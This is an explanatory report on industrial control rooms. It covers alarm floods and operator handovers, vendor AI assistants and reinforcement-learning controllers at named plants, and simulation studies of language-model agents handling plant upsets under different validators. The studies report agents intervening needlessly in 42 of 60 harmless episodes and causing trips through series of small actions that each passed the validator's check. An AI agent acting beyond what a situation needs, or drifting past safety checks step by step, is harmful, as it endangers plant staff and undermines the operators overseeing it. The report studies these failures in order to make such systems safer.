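| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures, AI aid | 31% | 45% |

The Bayesian network ranks the AI group third, while the logistic regression ranks it best, probably because the regression has a single coefficient for the group. It seems to treat the groups as a scale from 1 to 4, which pushes the estimates towards a steady improvement from one group to the next. The network doesn't have that restriction, so its ranking is probably closer to what happened. But the error rates of the last three groups in the flood did not differ significantly from one group to the next, so the experiment doesn't show whether the aid helps or harms in a flood.

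The network classified 89.5% of cases correctly and the regression 86%. Always predicting success would have been correct about 72% of the time, because most participants succeeded. The network still missed about 22% of the failures.

The number of alarms was the network's best predictor, ahead of the scenario itself. This is consistent with floods causing errors, but a participant who makes an error, such as letting the reactor heat up, also sets off more alarms. Because the count covered the whole scenario, it doesn't show how early a control room could have predicted the failure.

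Abbas and colleagues applied a different model to the plant and operator logs and report 95.8% accuracy. They suggest that such predictions could trigger more help, up to the AI asking for approval to automate the recovery. Approval would hand control from the operator to the automation during an upset. If the prediction were wrong, the request would interrupt an operator who was coping.

All of these results come from one simulator and mostly from students, who had not built up skill through years of manual control. The experiments therefore give some evidence about takeover time and awareness over a quarter of an hour, but none about the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

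### What a handover has to contain

Both the drum and the experiments point to four things that an operator needs to know at a handover. For the clogged outlet, a message sent together with the 80% alarm could read as follows:

| What the operator needs | Message for the drum |
|---|---|
| Time left | Trip in about 8 minutes if nothing changes |
| Current state | Level 80%, rising 1.2% a minute; outflow 43 gallons a minute below inflow |
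| What the automation has tried | Outlet valve fully open for the past 52 minutes |
| What it no longer controls | Drum level (feed still under automatic control) |

The operator needs to know how much time is left to decide whether to diagnose the fault or act at once. Amazu and colleagues found that participants were tempted to react immediately when a procedure required them to wait but did not specify how long. The estimate has to come from a reasonable forecast. Assuming a constant rate of rise would overestimate the time left by about 40 seconds, because the outlet is still clogging.

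The current state has to include the rate of change and the flows, since a level of 80% could be harmless or a few minutes from a trip. It should also include a likely cause if the automation has found one. The Turin aid could identify a fault and forecast ten minutes ahead, so it already had much of this information.

If the message left out what the automation had tried, the operator might spend several of the eight minutes trying to open a valve that is already open. The message should also show whether each attempt worked, since participants in Turin who couldn't tell if their actions were having any effect sometimes abandoned the recommended steps for incorrect ones. An AI agent would have to include any changes it made earlier to keep the plant steady, such as reducing the feed.

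The last item has to cover both what the automation has stopped controlling and what it still controls. If the operator cuts the feed to the drum while a model predictive controller is still managing the column that supplies it, the controller may raise the feed again to meet its targets. The operator will then be working against the controller without knowing it.

None of these experiments tested a four-part message, so the list is inferred from what went wrong without one. All four items give information about the plant and the automation, not instructions to the operator. This is an advantage because, in the 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, automation seemed to do less harm when it gave information than when it told the operator what to do.

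Amazu and colleagues recommend delaying an AI's suggestions so that operators use their own judgment first. A plant could follow that advice and still send the four facts immediately. Delaying the facts too would lose the early notice that probably accounts for part of the aid's benefit.

An even better message would come earlier, at seven and a half hours, when the valve was 80% open. It would warn the operator that the drum's controller would run out of range in two and a half hours. The operator could then send someone to look at the strainer, which might prevent the emergency handover.

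### Why handovers arrive together

An upset that causes an alarm flood tends to push many controllers out of range at once, for the same reason that it sets off many alarms. If the drum's outlet valve jams shut, its own controller can no longer move it, the flow controller downstream opens its valve fully without effect, and when the drum trips, the column's level controller runs out of range too.

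Layered control adds to this. In a cascade, putting the flow controller in manual means the level controller above it can no longer control the level. Engineers typically set up a model predictive controller to switch itself off when it loses an essential measurement or valve, and the operator then has to manage every setpoint it was handling. The Toledo operator who said that almost everything was in manual was describing the result of such a series of handovers.

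Manual loops and alarms together can overload an operator who could handle either alone, as the workload formula shows. Suppose an upset leaves eight loops in manual, and each needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes. That is a load of 0.8, which the operator can just about manage. Fifteen alarms in ten minutes, at 19 seconds each, add 0.48. The total is about 1.3, which is more than one person can do. Loops that get too little attention then drift past their limits and set off more alarms.

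Eight handover messages with four facts each would also give the operator 32 facts to read. Sorting the messages by time left and combining those with a common cause would help. If the automation can detect that one jammed valve caused several of the handovers, it can send a single message for them that names the valve. Otherwise, the operator has to find the connection while controlling eight loops by hand.

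## AI that warns, advises and acts in plants today

An AI that warned the operator early enough could prevent some of these handovers. An AI running in closed loop could add to them, because it is one more system that can stop working during an upset. Plants now use AI in both ways. Almost all published accounts come from vendors or from the plants that use their systems, so most of the performance figures are self-reported.

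### Warnings before the alarm

Honeywell, a maker of control systems, launched its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026. The tool uses large language models to analyse site data and advise the control room, according to Payne's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (2026). It runs inside Honeywell's DCS and leaves any action to the operator. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its warnings came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026).

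The most specific results come from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where the assistant monitors a unit that turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant had forecast five potential events there, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. The refinery's general manager was more cautious, saying the company believed the assistant "could contribute to safer operations".

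The notice a forecast can give depends on the fault. When the drum's outlet valve jams shut, the alarm follows within minutes, so there is nothing to detect ten minutes ahead. When the strainer clogs slowly, the valve position shows the fault for hours before the alarm. An average of 5 to 12 minutes therefore probably describes faults that develop gradually, and it includes only the events the software caught.

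Five correct forecasts mean little without the number of wrong ones, which Honeywell does not give. Suppose the software checks a unit every five minutes and wrongly raises a warning in 1% of checks, or about three times a day. If the unit has one real event a week, the operator gets about 20 false warnings for each true one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the ratio falls to about two to one, so the tool's usefulness depends on small differences in a rate that Honeywell has not published.

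False warnings are hard to count. If an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, the action may have prevented the alarm, or the warning may have been false. A plant could avoid this problem by running the software for a few months without showing operators its warnings, then comparing the warnings with the alarms that followed.

ControlRooms, a start-up in Texas, announced four agents in September 2026. The first learns how thousands of measurements normally move together and flags departures before the ordinary alarms sound. Another suggests remedies, drawing on the plant's documents and procedures. The other two record operators' spoken or typed notes and draft a summary for the next shift. The announcement in Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, does not mention the agents acting directly on the plant. The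 company says the system is live at more than 30 plants and is "cutting through false positives", but gives no false-positive rate. It also says that every alert and operator interaction makes the agents smarter. If so, their behaviour changes with use, and a false-warning rate measured in the first month might not hold a year later.

The shift summaries could help in a case like Toledo, where the night shift did not know that the day shift had closed the gas plant's outlet. But the agent could have included the closed valve in a summary only if a note or a valve signal had recorded it.

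Emerson, another control system maker, states in *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* that its AI does not control the process directly. The agents described there are for the company's Ovation control system and guide operators through work such as startups and alarm management. In December 2026, Emerson announced further agents outside the control room. *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reports that these belong to engineering and production software.

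### Advice about what to do

Chevron has tried to teach software which responses to alarms work best, using years of records showing each alarm, what the operator did and what happened next. Amit Jain, a process control engineer at the company, said in Control's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* that the first attempt, which used machine learning alone, produced "a lot of hallucinations".

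Jain explains that several things are always happening in a plant at once. An operator who moves a valve just after an alarm may be responding to something elsewhere, and the software can learn a false link between the alarm and the valve. Chevron and Honeywell therefore built a knowledge graph, a map of how the equipment, controls and shutdown logic connect, and combined it with the alarm records. A person checks each recommended response before it appears on the operator's console.

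This review takes place before an upset, as rationalization does, so the reviewer has time to think. During a flood, the operator sees only advice that someone has already approved. But a new kind of fault has no approved advice, and a response that suits one alarm may be wrong when other things have also failed.

Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS system, in use at chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, also only advises. Evonik said in November 2026 that the software reads current process data and shows recommendations on a dashboard, but the operator makes the final decision. The developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with physical models, then trained a fast AI model to reproduce the results. The AI model takes seconds to recommend an efficient way to run the plant, while the full simulation could take hours.

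Evonik reports that the first applications of COMPAS, which include separating 1-butene from similar molecules, have cut steam use per unit of product by about 6% and CO₂ by over 8.8%. If COMPAS fails, operators can presumably carry on as they did before. But part of the saving comes from reducing the margin that operators used to leave to be sure of product quality. With a smaller margin, a smaller disturbance can push the product out of specification, which could mean more alarms.

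Advisory mode may also be temporary. Evonik is working with Siemens on a wider system for autonomous plants. Henrik Hahn of Evonik says in Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* that new functions will start by observing or advising, then move to closed-loop control within set safety boundaries.

### Four years in closed loop at Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, has already made that move. JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The trade magazine Control reported, in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, that operators had to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control had managed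 the task.

Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's control system, trained a controller to do it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Training took about 30 trials on a simulator, a Yokogawa vice president writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Engineers then compared the controller's choices with past and live plant data. For six months the controller only gave advice, and operators typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS.

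The controller then began to set both valves itself. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it ran for 35 days without a break and that all the product met specifications. The companies had aimed for 30 days, and the run ended because of scheduled maintenance. Yokogawa (2023) adds that over about a year the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. That reduction is measured against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total consumption. By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to a manager at ENEOS Materials.

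It is not certain how well one trained model works after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications made during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new, more stable version started after the shutdown in early 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (logic that blocks unsafe actions) work as before. Operators can stop the AI at any time and return to normal DCS operation, but for these two valves that means adjusting them by hand. One adjustment every 15 minutes adds up to about 140,000 in four years, and the operators have missed most of that practice. Someone hired in 2023 may never have run the column manually for a whole shift. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice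 applies quite directly here, although nobody seems to have measured the effect.

One member of the plant's staff has described getting several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators had a way to stop it, but at least some wanted permission first. On the drum with 45 seconds between alarm and trip, a phone call could use up all the available time.

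The operators also found it hard to judge whether a strange move was a mistake or a better idea than their own. The moves seem to have been good, and the operators grew comfortable with them. That experience could make them slower to question a bad move later. Control reports no manual takeovers in the 35 days, and no one has shown this to be wrong, but a count of takeovers doesn't include times when an operator nearly stopped the AI.

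JSR and Yokogawa planned for the AI malfunctioning, but their announcement gives no details. No published account describes the controller failing in service, so as far as outsiders can tell, its handover to the operators is untested.

### Larger units and several agents

ENEOS, the parent group, has worked with the AI company Preferred Networks on two bigger systems at its Kawasaki refinery. The first has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023 (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*, 2023). The second has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that this unit has 930 sensors and that the AI monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. The companies say the AI system is more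 stable and efficient than manual operation, but they give no figures.

The crude unit is the same kind of equipment as Toledo's crude tower, and the AI's job includes keeping it steady when the refinery switches crude oils. A controller that handled these switches well would remove one source of upsets, such as the abrupt change of crude before the Toledo fire. But the Kawasaki announcement doesn't cover a switch during an emergency, with other units bypassed and many controllers in manual mode.

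Yokogawa's later project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several coordinated agents to control acid gas removal. In this process, a liquid amine absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then regenerates the amine. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. It also reports a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention" but doesn't give the number of interventions before or after.

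The published descriptions of Kawasaki and Fadhili omit how often the AI acts, how an operator stops it and what happens when it fails. The only related detail they include is that the Fadhili agents use the existing control system's safety functions. Failure is a more serious concern at these plants than at Yokkaichi, because if a lost measurement stopped a controller that was moving 13 valves, the operator might have to take over all 13 at once.

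### Agents for abnormal situations

These controllers mostly take over steady, repetitive work, while Honeywell's Experion Cognition is meant to handle disturbances that people have had to deal with until now. Honeywell (2026) introduced it in June after a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The company says the system's agents "proactively act on behalf of the operator" to resolve abnormal situations.

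It is unclear how freely the agents act. Graeme Laycock, a Honeywell director, says in Control's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* that the system makes changes "OK'd by the user", who can pause it and review its planned actions. This falls between advisory mode and closed loop, because a person decides and the agent carries out the decision. Honeywell's announcement refers to "automated decisions", which suggests more authority. Neither account makes clear which actions at Ruwais, if any, went ahead without approval.

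An operator can also approve an action long before it happens. Control's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) describes an operator telling Honeywell's assistant to reduce a feed rate if a certain temperature is reached. The assistant asks the operator to confirm the instruction, then waits for that temperature. If it is reached after a shift change, the new operator may see the feed fall without knowing why, unless the instruction was part of the shift handover.

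In an upset, such an agent might replace a faulty sensor's reading with a calculated value, as in Laycock's example. For the drum, it could estimate the level from the flows in and out, which would keep the loop in automatic and avoid a handover. But if the flow meters were off by 5 gallons a minute, or 1%, the controller would hold the calculated level at 50% while the real level rose three feet, to the 80% alarm point, in about 3 hours and 45 minutes. That would give the operator hours to get the sensor repaired, provided the operator knew the reading was an estimate.

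The results from Ruwais are projections. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports Borouge's statement that the trial indicated the "potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. Honeywell also cites predictions 5 to 10 minutes before alarms, the same lead time it gives for the Operations Assistant, one component of the new system. This lead time does not measure whether the agents' actions were right.

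None of these companies' published accounts includes a false-warning rate, the number of AI interventions per shift, how often operators overrode the AI or how often it handed control back. The closest figure is a claim of no takeovers in 35 days at Yokkaichi. The plants probably already have much of this information, since a DCS normally logs changes of setpoint and control mode. It would show how many actions an operator supervising an agent has to check each shift.

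### One operator for more of the plant

Experienced operators are retiring, and plants struggle to replace them. Honeywell says that Experion Cognition can increase an operator's "scope of responsibilities" and help less experienced operators run a plant with a veteran's knowledge. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) reports that the Operations Assistant is meant to give staff two years into their careers the insights of people with 20 years' experience. Axel Lorenz of Siemens also expects operators to "supervise a broader operational scope", in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*.

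Yokkaichi gives a rough idea of how much operator attention an AI controller can free. If each adjustment of the two valves took a minute, the AI saved about 7% of one person's time. At two minutes, it saved 13%. The true saving may be larger, because the staff called the work heavy and said that disturbances often required extra adjustments. It is still much less than the work of running another unit.

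In a more generous example, a plant uses the time AI saves to give each operator more equipment. Suppose routine work on one unit takes half of an operator's time, and AI cuts that to a quarter. Then a loss of steam upsets the whole plant, and each unit produces ten simple alarms in ten minutes, each taking 30 seconds to handle. As before, a load of 1 means the operator has no time left.

| Arrangement | Load on a quiet day | Load in the upset, AI still running | Load in the upset, AI stopped |
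|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, no AI | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |
| One unit, with AI | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Two units, with AI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

On a quiet day, the operator with two units and an AI is exactly as busy as the operator with one unit and no AI, so a manager would see no reason for concern. An upset in only one of the units would also be no worse than before, at a load of 1. An upset in both units at once would push the load above 1 unless the AI kept running and also took over half of the alarm work. If the plant leaves the operator with one unit instead, the AI gives the operator spare attention during an upset.

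The table leaves out the work of supervising the AI. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, told Chemical Processing that plants still need a person to make sure the AI isn't "going haywire". An operator running two units also has to check two sets of AI actions.

The claim about experience is more plausible for familiar problems. Chevron's approved library could give a new operator a response that a veteran worked out years ago. At Toledo, software with access to the report on the 2019 overflow might have pointed to the same route in 2022. For a fault with no precedent, the library has no answer, and a new operator has little experience with which to judge an improvised one.

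A trial during normal operation could easily miss this difference. In the Center for Operator Performance tests, students without AI did as well as working operators at the lower alarm rate. An inexperienced person using AI might therefore perform as well as a veteran on an ordinary day even if the AI contributed nothing.

Honeywell's Laycock also says Experion Cognition reduces operators' peak workload, which is the claim that matters most for staffing. A plant could test this claim on a training simulator before changing anyone's job. New and experienced operators could each run two units through a simulated loss of steam, and the plant could compare how they cope with the AI running, with no AI, and with an AI that stops five minutes into the upset.

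## Language-model agents in simulated plants

Simulations can supply some of the counts missing from the companies' accounts, because a researcher can run the same upset with and without an agent and record every action. Two studies from 2026 did this with agents built on large language models, and both let the agents act without a person's approval. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), from the petrochemical company SABIC, tested whether such an agent could keep a simulated plant running through upsets. *OperAItor*, from Imperial College London, compared five ways of checking an agent's proposals before they reach the plant.

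### From the alarm to the valve

Both studies use roughly the same sequence. For the drum with the slowly clogging strainer, it would go like this:

1. The level reaches 80%, and the alarm starts the agent.
2. Ordinary software summarises the plant: level 80% and rising 1.2% a minute, outlet valve fully open, about eight minutes to the trip.
3. The language model reads the summary, diagnoses a blocked outlet and proposes a supervisory action, such as a 10% cut in the drum's feed.
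4. The validator accepts the cut, or sends it back with the reason for the rejection.
5. The new setpoint goes to the feed's flow controller, which moves the valve as usual.

Alhazmi's agent proposes one action at a time, while *OperAItor* allows up to three commands in one plan.

The agent's success depends heavily on what the summary includes. Alhazmi's summary lists how soon each measurement would reach its limit, which valves can't open any further, and where the flows in and out don't balance. At first it gave the target and measured values for the product's composition, but not the difference between them. When the target fell from 54% to 40%, the agent did nothing in any of three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary included the difference, the agent corrected the composition in all nine runs that needed it.

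The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues describes two main types of validator. A rule-based validator checks whether the equipment exists, the setpoint is in range and the action suits the plant's current state. It takes almost no compute, but it can't predict how the process will respond. For the drum, it would pass a 3% cut in the feed, even though only a cut of about 9% stops the level rising. A validator that simulates the plant would catch this, but it takes longer to run and is only as accurate as its model. If the model assumed a clean strainer, it would predict that the level was about to fall, and the validator would pass the 3% cut too.

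### Alhazmi's test

Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers also test alarm classifiers. The plant trips if the reactor gets too hot, the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, or any of three vessels gets too full or too empty. Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 hours. The basic controls are sufficient on their own in five scenarios. In another five, the pressure rises under these controls until the plant trips. In the remaining three, the target for the product's composition changes by more than the controls can track.

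These basic controls are weaker than the plant's published control scheme because Alhazmi switched off two parts of it, one that corrects the composition of the reactor feed and one that cuts production as the plant nears a limit. The agent could switch either part back on, change any of nine setpoints, run one of four prepared procedures such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or order a shutdown, which counted as a failure. It could not move valves directly.

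| Control of the plant | Episodes within limits (of 39) | Fault identified | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | 24 | – | – |
| Full published controls | 39 | – | – |
| Agent: Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Agent: Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | $1.31 |
| Agent: GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | $0.67 |
| Agent: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

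The main model, Sonnet-5 at high effort, kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes, including the 15 in which the plant tripped under the basic controls. The full published set of conventional controls did equally well. The agent gave up more production, running one of the reactant feeds about 19% lower than the full controls did in those 15 episodes.

An episode counts as correctly diagnosed if the agent named the right fault on any of its calls, so the diagnosis figures are higher than the accuracy of its final diagnoses.

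Fifteen rescues are also too few to establish a low failure rate. An agent that failed in 18% of dangerous upsets would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 15 without a failure. Hazard analysts typically assume that an operator fails one in ten times when called on to act, so the result can't show that the agent is more reliable than that. The 15 episodes are also less informative than 15 different upsets would be, because they are five scenarios, each run with three sets of noise.

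The agent also had plenty of time. In the episode that Alhazmi describes in most detail, the pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours, and the plant tripped at about 6 hours under the basic controls. By comparison, an operator of the drum with the jammed valve has 45 seconds between alarm and trip.

### Fixed rules kept the plant safe as well

Alhazmi also wrote a fixed table of ordinary alarm responses. It cuts production when the pressure is critical, switches on the disabled protections when alarms persist, and adjusts the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounds. The table used the same summary, actions and validator as the agent and kept the plant within limits just as well, but it identified only 2 of the 15 dangerous faults, while the agent identified all 15.

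The rules could do this because switching the disabled protections back on solves the dangerous scenarios. Engineers had already prepared every response the scenarios needed. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where a set of rules already captures the problem, and the Tennessee Eastman test may be such a case.

A correct diagnosis could still tell a maintenance crew what to repair, and in one episode it seems to have decided the outcome. The reactor feed had the wrong composition while the plant was running at high production. At low reasoning effort, Sonnet-5 diagnosed a sticking valve and kept changing setpoints until a vessel overfilled at 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the composition problem, switched on the right protection and cut production in stages while the protection took effect. Alhazmi acknowledges that this is a single pair of runs,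 but it suggests that diagnosis would matter more in upsets that the prepared protections don't cover.

### Needless actions and agent-caused trips

The agents often acted when they should have left the plant alone. Across the four configurations, they intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. The validator passed those interventions, and all but one of the 42 episodes ended without harm.

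In the other one, GLM-5.2 mistook a random variation in the feed, which the basic controls would have corrected, for several faults at once. It switched on protections, cut production and moved setpoints until the liquid level in a vessel fell too low and the plant tripped at 16.5 hours.

Three of the 156 agent episodes ended in a trip: this one, the low-effort Sonnet-5 episode with the sticking-valve diagnosis, and another with GLM-5.2. In that last episode, the model correctly identified a composition problem and responded well. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened, and its corrections overfilled a vessel.

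In both GLM-5.2 episodes, each action was acceptable by itself. The validator simulated six hours ahead and compared each proposal with doing nothing from that moment. One of its tests rejected an action that would bring a predicted trip forward by more than six minutes, so an action that brought it forward by five could pass. The next proposal was compared with doing nothing from the new, slightly worse situation. A series of small steps can therefore lead to a trip without any of them failing the check. The simulation also had no information about the actual disturbance, so it could predict a safe result for an action that later contributed to a trip.

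The basic controls never tripped the plant in either of these two scenarios, so the agent caused both trips. Even one trip in 60 harmless episodes could be too many, because a real plant probably has many more harmless disturbances than dangerous ones. With 60 harmless disturbances for every dangerous one, an agent with that record would cause about as many trips as it prevented. A single trip is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and two of the four configurations had no trips. Still, a test made up mostly of dangerous upsets would miss this problem.

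Alhazmi then tested how much the validator had contributed by rerunning Sonnet-5 at high effort without the simulation check, and again with no validator at all. Both versions kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes. In the original runs, the simulation check had rejected no proposals and the rule checks only three, all at or just past a fixed limit. When the agent carried out its original proposals in those three episodes, the outcome was the same.

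### Five ways to check a proposal

*OperAItor* tested smaller models against a wider range of equipment failures. It simulates a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and purifies the product in a distillation column. The plant has eight regulatory loops and five pumps that each have a standby. The 20 scenarios include failed pumps, a leaking drum, a biased pressure sensor and a loss of cooling, with up to three faults at a time. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant stop.

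The study compared five arrangements:

- **No validator.** The first proposal that the control system can execute goes to the plant.
- **Language-model judge.** A second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal.
- **Simulation.** An exact copy of the plant, faults included, runs the proposal for 30 minutes. If no proposal restores normal operation, the validator can still apply the best one that improves on doing nothing.
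- **Rules.** The agent has to cite real plant data, name the hazard, have authority for the action and follow the relevant procedure.
- **Rules and simulation.** The proposal also has to pass a 30-minute forecast.

The rules come from a framework called ADMIT. *ADMITBench* (2026) explains how to evaluate industrial advice with ADMIT, and says that the current release is not a way to approve systems for use.

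The forecast in the last arrangement measures how much room is left before a trip. For a high limit *L*, a normal value *s*₀ and a predicted value *s*, the margin is

$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_0}$$

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The validator rejects a proposal if it would cross a limit, or if its lowest margin would be more than 0.2 below the lowest margin with no action. For example, the drum has a normal level of 50% and a trip at 90%, so its margin at 80% is 0.25. If the level would peak at 80% with no action, a proposal that raises the peak to 87% passes because it lowers the margin by 0.175, but one that raises the peak to 89% fails because it lowers the margin by 0.225.

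The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the first row, the agent could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it decided once, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

| Model | No validator | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
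| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every agent did better than no agent, even without a validator. But each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

Without an agent, the faults cost $399,000 over the 20 scenarios, compared with fault-free operation. About 90% of that comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the savings mostly reflect differences in the number of stops. With Llama, the smallest model, the agent saved $109,000 without a validator, $70,000 with the judge and $235,000 with the rules. The models were cheap to run. The 100 GPT-5 nano runs in the table's second row together cost $1.58 in usage fees, excluding the computing for the simulations.

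### Why rules helped the smallest model and a judge did not

For Llama, the rules cut the number of stops from 13 to 7, apparently mostly by getting the model to act. In four scenarios, a single pump fails and the remedy is to start its standby. Llama took no action in any of the four without a validator, but with the rules it started a standby pump within two and a half minutes of the fault. These four scenarios probably account for most of the six stops avoided.

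*OperAItor* suggests that filling in the required record guided the model. The model had to name the hazard, the evidence and the procedure, and a rejection indicated what to fix. The experiment can't confirm this, because the versions with rules may also have differed from the others in how they planned the response.

The judge gave Llama no such structure. The judge had written criteria, but it was the same small model that made the proposal, so it was likely to miss the same errors. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about plant design, where a reviewing agent built on the designer's model is not truly independent. A judge can also do harm. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the judge approved some actions that preceded a trip and rejected others that might have helped, and the number of stops rose from 9 to 11.

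There are reasons to be cautious about the rules' success. Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz, who wrote *OperAItor*, also helped develop ADMIT, and the rules were based on plant data that included the 20 benchmark cases. A real plant would have to write its rules before knowing which faults would occur. In a separate test with proposals designed to break the rules, the checks blocked 12 of 20 cases, and the study doesn't explain the other eight.

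### Faults that no single action could fix

The table repeatedly shows a count of seven stops, probably because seven scenarios were particularly hard. Three of them involve a leaking drum, and four involve a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid.

For the cooling faults, *OperAItor* checked whether any agent could have succeeded. It simulated a list of single actions, including starting a standby pump, cutting production and changing the column's temperature setpoints. None of them kept the plant within its limits.

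The condenser model shows why. The cooling water valve is normally about 60% open, and the fault reduces the condenser's effectiveness to 20%. Opening the valve fully gives 1.67 times the normal water flow, but at the same temperatures this removes only about a third of the usual heat. Vapour builds up, too little liquid reaches the drum below, and the plant stops because the pressure gets too high or the level in a vessel gets too low. In the scenario with only this fault, the plant stops 13 minutes after the cooling fails.

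*OperAItor* doesn't rule out that a combination of actions might still work. When no listed action was safe, its reference policy escalated the problem instead of continuing to try. For a real operator, an early message that no single action will keep the plant running could be more useful than a series of failed attempts, because it would leave more of the 13 minutes for an orderly shutdown.

### Why the two studies disagree about validators

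Alhazmi's agent did equally well without a validator, while *OperAItor* found that validators helped a lot in some cases. Most of the difference seems to come from how often the model made bad proposals. Sonnet-5 at high effort made hardly any, so its validator had almost nothing to stop. Llama often failed to propose anything useful. *OperAItor*'s other three models fell in between, and when they made few decisions, validators barely changed their results.

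The number of decisions also matters. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, it stopped the plant nine times without a validator and five times with either the rules or the simulation as validator. When it made fewer decisions, it stopped the plant seven times without a validator and five to seven times with one. An agent that acts more often has more chances to do damage, although the two versions also diagnosed faults differently.

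In one scenario, a vent valve failed slowly, and GPT-5 nano responded by repeatedly cutting production and changing the pressure setpoint. The vent recovered, but the agent's corrections had drained a drum elsewhere in the plant, and the plant stopped at about 237 minutes. The simulation validator selected a different response, which kept the plant running.

Alhazmi's version without a validator also kept several safeguards. The agent still couldn't move valves directly, and it could consult the simulator before making a proposal. Alhazmi removed the validator only from the most careful of the four configurations. The validator rejected 27 of GLM-5.2's proposals, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. The finding covers only one strong model on one set of fairly forgiving upsets, so it is weak evidence for running an agent without a validator.

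### Slow answers and typical mistakes

*OperAItor* paused the simulated plant while the agent was working, which a real plant can't do. With GPT-5 nano and few decisions, the average decision took 8 seconds without a validator, 20 with the judge, 28 with the rules, 99 with the rules and simulation, and 118 with the simulation alone. The models run on a local computer were slower. Mistral averaged 405 seconds per decision with the simulation.

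For some faults, that would be too late. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took about 2 minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves roughly 290 seconds to respond. Qwen and Mistral both took longer than that on average in the two arrangements that used simulation. They might decide faster than average on a simple pump failure, but the published stop counts are based on the assumption that decision time doesn't matter.

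Alhazmi added a fixed three-minute delay between decision and action. On the drum with the jammed valve, this agent would act more than two minutes too late.

Delay also caused problems in an earlier experiment on real equipment. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models control two small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. Decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters and 12 seconds on a simulated copy that waited for the model. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model was working, so its information went out of date and it needed more attempts. The model, GPT-3.5, also held the temperature less accurately than a PID controller. It sometimes ignored heat losses, and in one example its forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Newer models are much more capable, but the real equipment would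 still change while they worked.

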